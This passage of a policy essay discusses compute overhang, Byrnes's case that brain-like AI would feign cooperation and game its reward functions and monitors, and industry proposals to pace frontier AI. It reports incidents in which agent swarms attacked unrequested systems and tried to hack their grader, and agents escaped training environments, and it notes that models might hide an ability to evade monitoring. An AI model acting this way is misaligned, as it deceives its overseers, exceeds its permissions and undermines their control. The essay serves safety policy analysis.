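| 64 | 6.6×10²² | 47,000-fold | 6.7 years |
| 10,000 | 1.0×10²⁵ | 300-fold | 3.5 years |
| 300,000 | 3.1×10²⁶ | 10-fold | 1.4 years |

The calculation assumes that the method runs well on today's chips and that a million chips can run it together. It doesn't show how much the method would gain from the extra compute.

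A plateau would make the overhang larger. If the stock of chips tripled every year for three years while models barely improved, the stock would be 27 times as large when somebody found a better method.

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that people who think language models will fall short should not count on a long delay. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but most of that time went into scaling up, which developers have now done. To estimate the wait for the next big idea, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *T* years has an even chance of lasting another *T*. In its usual form, the chance of waiting more than *t* years is

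T / (T + t)

Nine years have passed since the transformer, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important idea within three years. It also gives a 25% chance, within about five years, of an advance as big as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010. These forecasts are weak because the rule uses no information about current research, but they do show that anyone confident of a long delay needs a further argument. *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, an earlier forum post, similarly argues that 10 or 20 years is long enough to invent and refine techniques that don't exist yet.

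### Would today's safety work carry over?

In *Foom and Doom 1* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects a "brain-like" kind of AI to overtake language models. He thinks the human cortex uses a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. Once somebody does anything impressive with it, he expects superintelligence to take at most about 30 more person-years of work. Training might eventually need only a gaming GPU, in which case rules for large data centres would be little help.

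Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) explains why safety work on language models would carry over poorly to a different kind of AI. A language model gets most of its abilities by imitating people. Byrnes illustrates this with partly made-up odds of a model producing a correct proof: 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after pretraining and 30% after reinforcement learning. Pretraining accounts for 95% of that improvement on a logarithmic scale. Later training mostly selects among behaviours the model already picked up from human text, many of them decent.

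A brain-like AI would get its behaviour from rewards. If it saw a man queueing for ice cream, it would learn how to get ice cream but would not acquire a wish to wait its turn. It would likewise treat kindness as a fact about people that it could use. Byrnes concludes that such an AI would by default pretend to be cooperative until it had a chance to do otherwise.

That would make the reward function, the code that scores the AI's behaviour, extremely important. Programs trained by reinforcement learning are good at finding loopholes in such code. One Tetris program paused the game indefinitely to avoid losing. Developers could train a second model to recognise bad behaviour and use its verdicts as the reward, but Byrnes expects a strong learner to conclude that it should avoid getting caught.

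Testing would be harder as well. A brain-like AI would keep learning while it worked, so a system that passed a test in January might have different abilities and aims by June. Using a weaker, trusted AI to check a small sample of its decisions would not help much. If the AI had spent six months building a company, each decision would depend on everything it had learned in that time, and the checker would have to learn most of it too.

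The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied in the discussion of *Foom and Doom 1* that a weak version of the method would come first. It might need 1,000 times more compute than a human brain uses in a lifetime, and developers would probably combine it with language models to get useful results sooner. Greenblatt expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on a very big cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. The first convincing experiment would then use closer to 300,000 chips than 64, a training run large enough for regulators to notice. Greenblatt accepts that data centres built for language models would speed up the change.

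Another commenter added that evolution works in small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it appeared. Someone else replied that a person who copies a steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. Byrnes answers that a weak version of the algorithm would attract little notice, because it would do nothing that language models couldn't already do, and that adding imitation would hold it back.

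The game of Go provides a little evidence about how quickly AI could go from human-level to superhuman ability. Greenblatt estimates that a program like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times more compute to go from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best player's. If compute grew fivefold a year, that increase would take two to three and a half years. A developer whose first success used 10,000 chips or fewer could make the increase in a single training run. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a method for general intelligence might improve more slowly.

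Events since 2025 count somewhat against Byrnes, who thought language models were not competent enough to make a huge difference in overseeing more powerful AI. Language models have solved famous mathematical problems and, on METR's estimate, helped speed up Anthropic's research. But Byrnes also warned that language models would become more dangerous if developers relied more on reinforcement learning and less on imitation, and developers have been moving in that direction. Part of Byrnes's argument could therefore apply even if nobody builds a brain-like AI.

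Byrnes thinks the problem may be solvable, because programmers would write the reward function and most people's brains show that some reward function can produce kindness. Nobody yet knows how to write one that does. The whole dispute is conjecture because the method doesn't exist, but it is a good reason to spend some safety money on systems other than language models. Security against theft, incident reporting and access for outside evaluators would remain useful with either kind of AI.

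### If capability arrives early

Of the ways the bet could be wrong, advanced AI arriving early has the most direct evidence, because METR has estimated that Anthropic's progress nearly doubled in speed. Bengio and colleagues warn that decades of progress could happen in years if AI speeds up AI research much further.

If progress sped up, existing safety techniques would still apply to models of the same kind, but people would have less time to improve them. Effective compute has been growing 10- to 30-fold a year. If progress became twice as fast, two years of growth would happen in one, and a regulator that reviewed its rules annually would face 100- to 900-fold growth between reviews.

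Money would be plentiful because AI shares would probably rise sharply, but training a researcher takes years and building a government testing team takes many months. Much of the money would therefore be spent on AI systems to do safety research, and people would have to trust those systems before they could rely on the results.

### Measures that hold up in every case

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. Governments can reduce the problem by starting with measures that don't depend on which forecast is right.

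Safety measures triggered by a model's measured capability are the best example of planning that still works if the bet is wrong. They would apply to a cheap copy of a dangerous model made during a plateau, and to a model built with a new method that needed little compute. However, capabilities can advance faster than developers test for them, and an AI that keeps learning can gain an ability after passing the tests. Developers should also test on fixed dates and while a system is in use. They could tell regulators whenever a new method matched their best model with a tenth of the compute, which would give some warning of an overhang, where existing compute could suddenly support much more capable models.

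Better software security and defences against biological attack help no matter who builds AI or how. Multi-year grants from donors who don't hold most of their wealth in AI shares would keep safety research going through a crash. Advocates can protect their credibility by arguing from what models have already done, so that their case still holds if AI advances more slowly than predicted.

Other measures are each useful mainly in one scenario. Rules about who may buy a bankrupt developer's models matter mostly if developers run short of money. Research on reward functions for brain-like AI matters mostly if Byrnes is right about the next method. Powers to stop a training run within days would be most useful if advanced capabilities arrived earlier than expected.

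### Preparing for a stall that does not come

Some preparations for a stall have little downside, such as moving donors' money out of AI shares, but postponing safety work could do great harm. Suppose a government can set up a testing body for $300 million, and starting late would add $10 billion to the expected harm if progress continued. Even if the body would be useless in a stall, postponing it makes sense only if the chance of a stall is above 97%. These figures are invented, but a government would need to be very confident of a stall to justify postponing safety work whenever the harm from delay is much larger than the saving.

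That confidence is hard to justify. OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat for years before it began to fall quickly, but its models kept improving during those years. A government that had waited because the curve was flat would have missed those gains and then had only months to prepare for the next ones.

Bengio and colleagues suggest watching progress on real-world tasks, the rate of algorithmic innovation and how often new kinds of ability appear. If all three slowed for a year or more, a government would have a better reason to scale back, though it should keep enough trained staff to start again quickly.

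## Proposals to limit the pace of scaling

Few AI company leaders are preparing for scaling to stall. By late 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI thought scaling was working so well that developers should slow it down to give safety work time to keep up. They call this pacing. Many of their staff had asked for it earlier. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, counts 1,134 AI company employees who joined a call for pacing in July.

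Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a first plan in September. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI suggested limits based on pretraining loss. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would check | What a developer would give up |
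|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September | How fast capability grows without safety checks | Outside evaluators working inside each company | Some speed, and secrecy about its training methods |
| Pachocki, 22 November | Pretraining loss, alongside other measures | Each developer would commit itself | Better pretrained models, until it could monitor them well enough |
| Amodei, 30 November | Risky training runs, and the use of a much stronger model to build the next | Auditors, resident evaluators and the government | Perhaps 60 to 90 days of a new model's help with research |
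| Altman and Brockman, 30 November | How far AI's abilities exceed people's | Not stated | Any model above the agreed limit |

### Amodei's plan and the waiting period

Two things persuaded Amodei that developers had to slow down. The first was that AI had been speeding up the development of the next generation of AI since about the summer. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm that is more capable and no better aligned could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He argues that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

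The September plan has three steps. Companies would first let outside evaluators work alongside their staff. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and finally their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. The second step needs government help, partly because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

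The November essay turns this into an outline for legislation that includes risk assessments, testing and audits, resident evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and powers to control the pace of frontier development. Under the speed limit, which is the newest part, a developer that trained a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

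Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. That goes further than Anthropic's plans in October, when it offered little beyond access for evaluators.

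A waiting period of a given length slows AI development by a larger factor when development is already fast. This assumes that each model takes a fixed time to produce its successor and can't start until the wait is over.

| Time to build the next model with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 134 days | 180 days | 210 days |
| 30 days | 44 days | 90 days | 120 days |
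| 10 days | 24 days | 70 days | 100 days |

When each model takes four months, Anthropic's wait adds only 12% to that time. If AI cut the time to ten days, the same wait would more than double it, so a fixed wait slows developers little now and restrains them most in the runaway case that worries Amodei. The table overstates the effect, though, because staff and older models can keep working on the successor during the wait.

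The rule also needs to define "much stronger", or a developer could avoid it by making many small improvements. It would have to cover customers too, because otherwise a rival could rent the new model and use it for research while the company that built it waited.

### Pachocki's limits on loss

In *An Alien Mind*, published a week before Amodei's first essay, Pachocki (2026) wrote that early results with reasoning models convinced him in mid-2023 that he would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary, also titled *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki now expects recursive self-improvement within a few years and says that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if it has to, but can't solve the problem alone. He wants enforced, formal safety requirements and international coordination. The requirements would determine when companies could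 continue scaling, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*.

Pachocki's November essay suggested how to measure progress towards such a limit. As Kaplan describes the proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. OpenAI published its own losses as a first step, although this showed competitors how far it had got.

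The main advantage of limiting loss rather than compute is that loss measures what a training run achieved, regardless of how much compute it used. A member of METR's staff, whom Mowshowitz quotes under the pseudonym Tenobrus, called loss "directionally much better than just compute" because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP per run, for example, would have allowed most of the Claude models released in 2026. A developer also knows the loss before reinforcement learning begins, so a limit could take effect before the model learns to act as an agent.

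The effect of such a limit depends almost entirely on where it is set. At OpenAI's 2026 rate, a developer at 0.76 would reach a limit of 0.70 in less than five months and a limit of 0.60 in about a year. Nobody can say with much confidence which of those levels is dangerous.

### Altman and Brockman's limits, and OpenAI's pauses

Altman and Brockman also favour perplexity, the same measure on another scale. Their first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Later limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

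Amodei wants time to make AI safe, but Altman and Brockman argue that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). On that view, solving alignment would not be enough to justify removing the limit.

But as Constantin points out, the essay leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check it and what would happen to a company that broke it. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary with the same title as the essay, calls the essay a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That fairly describes what the essay commits OpenAI to, since it sets no number that the company could exceed.

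OpenAI's conduct is better evidence of its intentions. 罗 (2026) reports in *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后* that on 26 September OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its newest model, and all use of the model with tools, after an agent escaped from its closed training environment. Heath (2026) had reported an earlier pause in August. According to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, the company was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety after an unreleased model got out. OpenAI describes the September pause as having "a real competitive cost", and Altman ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026 because so much safety work remained.

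Both halts followed a problem, but a pacing limit would require a developer to stop even when no problem was apparent. Anthropic's six-week delay is closer to such a limit, since Amodei says no particular security incident prompted it.

### Kaplan's objections to loss as a limit

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool with three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets them out.

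Pretraining loss doesn't measure the capabilities that reinforcement learning (RL) adds, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. This is a serious flaw. A limit on pretraining would still restrain RL somewhat, because RL can't improve a smaller pretrained model as much, but the progress from GPT-4o to o3 suggests that developers could go a long way with RL before reaching that limit.

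Developers could also game the measure. Kaplan thinks a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable, at almost no cost. To comply with a minimum loss of 0.70, the developer of a model with a loss of 0.69 would only have to lower the typical probability the model gives the correct token from 50.2% to 49.7%. At OpenAI's 2026 rate of progress, that would hide about three weeks of improvement. Hiding six months would require raising the loss by 0.078, which evaluators with access to the training code would have a better chance of noticing.

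Even honest developers would need a common test in place of their own code. If they published the test text, it could end up in training data. Keeping it secret would require a trusted outsider to hold it and run every company's unreleased models on it.

The third objection is that the limit might make AI less safe. Companies that could not improve pretraining would put more effort into RL, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, simulated tasks in which software scores the model's behaviour, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Lorica highlights a related worry from Kaplan's post, that developers would use the time to find better training methods and might then be able to jump well past the old limit as soon as it rose.

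Alongside loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan also thinks these measures could work with Amodei's waiting period. They could, for instance, help decide which models are strong enough to require one.

Each measure has a weakness. Measuring overall capability would catch a model like o3, but only after it exists. The ability to evade monitoring is most directly related to the danger, but a model that was good at evasion might hide that ability too. The speed-up of research matters most for self-improvement but is very hard to measure. Estimates for Anthropic range from 1.1 to 2.9, so a company that had promised to stop at 2 could plausibly argue that it was still well below the limit.

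There is a good case for keeping loss as one measure among several. It takes little effort to measure, is available early, and keeps changing after models have reached top scores on most exams. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, calls it a natural metric for many kinds of pacing. A sudden fall in loss could require a developer to let evaluators examine the model before RL starts, even if nobody knows exactly which value is dangerous. Pachocki's own proposal includes other measurements, so the two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests.

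### Would rivals comply?

Every developer would be safer if all of them slowed down, but each would gain by carrying on while the others waited. In the race model, a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. Even a developer that isn't greedy might break an agreement because it suspects that a rival already has.

How quickly cheating is detected therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a developer that secretly exceeded the limit would earn an extra $1 billion a month until its rivals found out. The agreement would then collapse, and the developer would lose the $6 billion that the agreement was worth to it. Cheating would be profitable only if it stayed hidden for more than six months. If evaluators would notice within one month, the developer would do better to comply.

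Outsiders who judge by product launches would be slow to notice that a developer had broken a limit. 机器之心 points out that Anthropic's charts of 4 December include three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and that the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. If the August model had broken a limit, the public would have waited more than three months for figures that showed it.

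The measures that are easiest to check are also the easiest to get around. Inspectors can count chips and estimate a data centre's electricity use from outside, but those figures don't reflect gains in efficiency. A model's loss reflects those gains, but only someone inside the company can measure it. This is a strong argument for resident evaluators whichever limit developers choose, and Amodei's September essay calls them the key step for verifying any commitment.

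Governments could also limit the compute used for research. According to 罗, Amodei's September plan leaves room to discuss limits on training compute and on how fast AI develops AI. A cap on the chips available to research agents would directly limit self-improvement. But the same chips can switch between serving customers and running experiments within a day, so inspectors would need records of what every cluster was doing. Better agents would also get more research out of the same chips, so governments would have to keep lowering the cap.

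Developers have found it easier to agree in principle on limiting the pace of scaling than to settle the terms. Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed Amodei's September essay, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called it a step in the right direction. Altman says companies have promised to develop safety standards under an agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. When talking to OpenAI's staff in September, he raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause, and *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) noted that consensus with competitors might be difficult. Altman later took employees through three proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will soon find out how hard it is to bring every frontier developer into one plan.

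Developers outside the agreement could catch up during each delay. In hacking, where the best open-weight model trails by six or seven months, a 90-day delay could use up almost half the lead. The lead would shrink less against followers that copy the leaders' released models. Amodei would keep US export controls on chips while seeking an agreement with China. So far the two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but far from a shared limit on training.

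Compute contracts are less of an obstacle to short delays than their size suggests. Anthropic owes about $8.2 billion for every six weeks of the year to September 2027, whether or not it trains anything. But on Dylan Patel's figures, pretraining Mythos took less than 4% of the capacity that Anthropic will have by the end of 2026. If the next run is of similar size, postponing it would free about $330 million of that $8.2 billion in compute, which could go to customers or other experiments. In September, OpenAI was so short of capacity that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan.

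The larger cost comes later, from selling an older model for longer, but Anthropic could easily survive six weeks of that. Halting all research and training would be harder to sustain, since Dylan Patel estimates that only about 40% of developers' compute serves customers. Anthropic would still pay about $3.5 billion a month for the rest, and would struggle to find buyers for all of it at once. Several years of slower progress might also bring in too little revenue to meet the contracts. Developers that have bet on scaling can therefore accept short delays but have a strong reason to resist long ones.

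### Critics of pacing

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, often by making it too expensive for newcomers to compete. Audits and resident evaluators could do this, because they cost a small company a larger share of its revenue. Limits on the most capable models are harder to explain as regulatory capture, because the leading developers would reach them first and have to wait while everyone else caught up. Whether Sacks is right therefore depends on the details, especially whether the law exempts developers far from the frontier.

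Karpf (2026) raises a similar suspicion in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, though he wants more regulation. He objects to AI companies writing it. He believes Amodei is sincere, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down, that every proposal in the September essay would benefit the company, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public.

Karpf's best argument is that evaluators working inside AI companies are unlikely to stay independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and threatens heavy fines. Without that pressure, Karpf expects the evaluators to act more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that an evaluator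 who sits among its staff and does similar work for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one of those jobs. If the evaluator gets the same pay, the money will probably come from Anthropic's investors.

Amodei's November essay calls for legislation, which would partly address this by preventing companies from withdrawing access at will. METR's record is mixed because it has publicly criticised Anthropic's safety case, which a captured auditor would be unlikely to do, but only with Anthropic's permission to publish. A legal right of access would not solve the problem of pay. A public body or an industry-wide levy could fund the evaluators, and a rule could stop them from joining a company they had recently inspected.

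Other critics think pacing is far too weak a measure. They argue that nobody knows how to control AI much smarter than people, so approaching it more slowly would only postpone disaster. Some want the US and China to lead an agreement that would cap the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban research towards superintelligence, while letting people keep using today's AI.

Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, largely for the same reasons he gives for building AI. He believes developers can build it safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. Supporters of a stop can reply that this leaves the decision with a company that has to grow quickly to pay for its compute.

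A stop would be simpler to police in one respect. Any training run above the cap would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to judge whether a developer's safeguards were good enough for the next step. But a secret run would bring a greater reward if everyone else had stopped, and better methods would keep reducing the number of chips such a run needed. The agreement would therefore have to cover research as well as data centres, even though research is much harder to observe.
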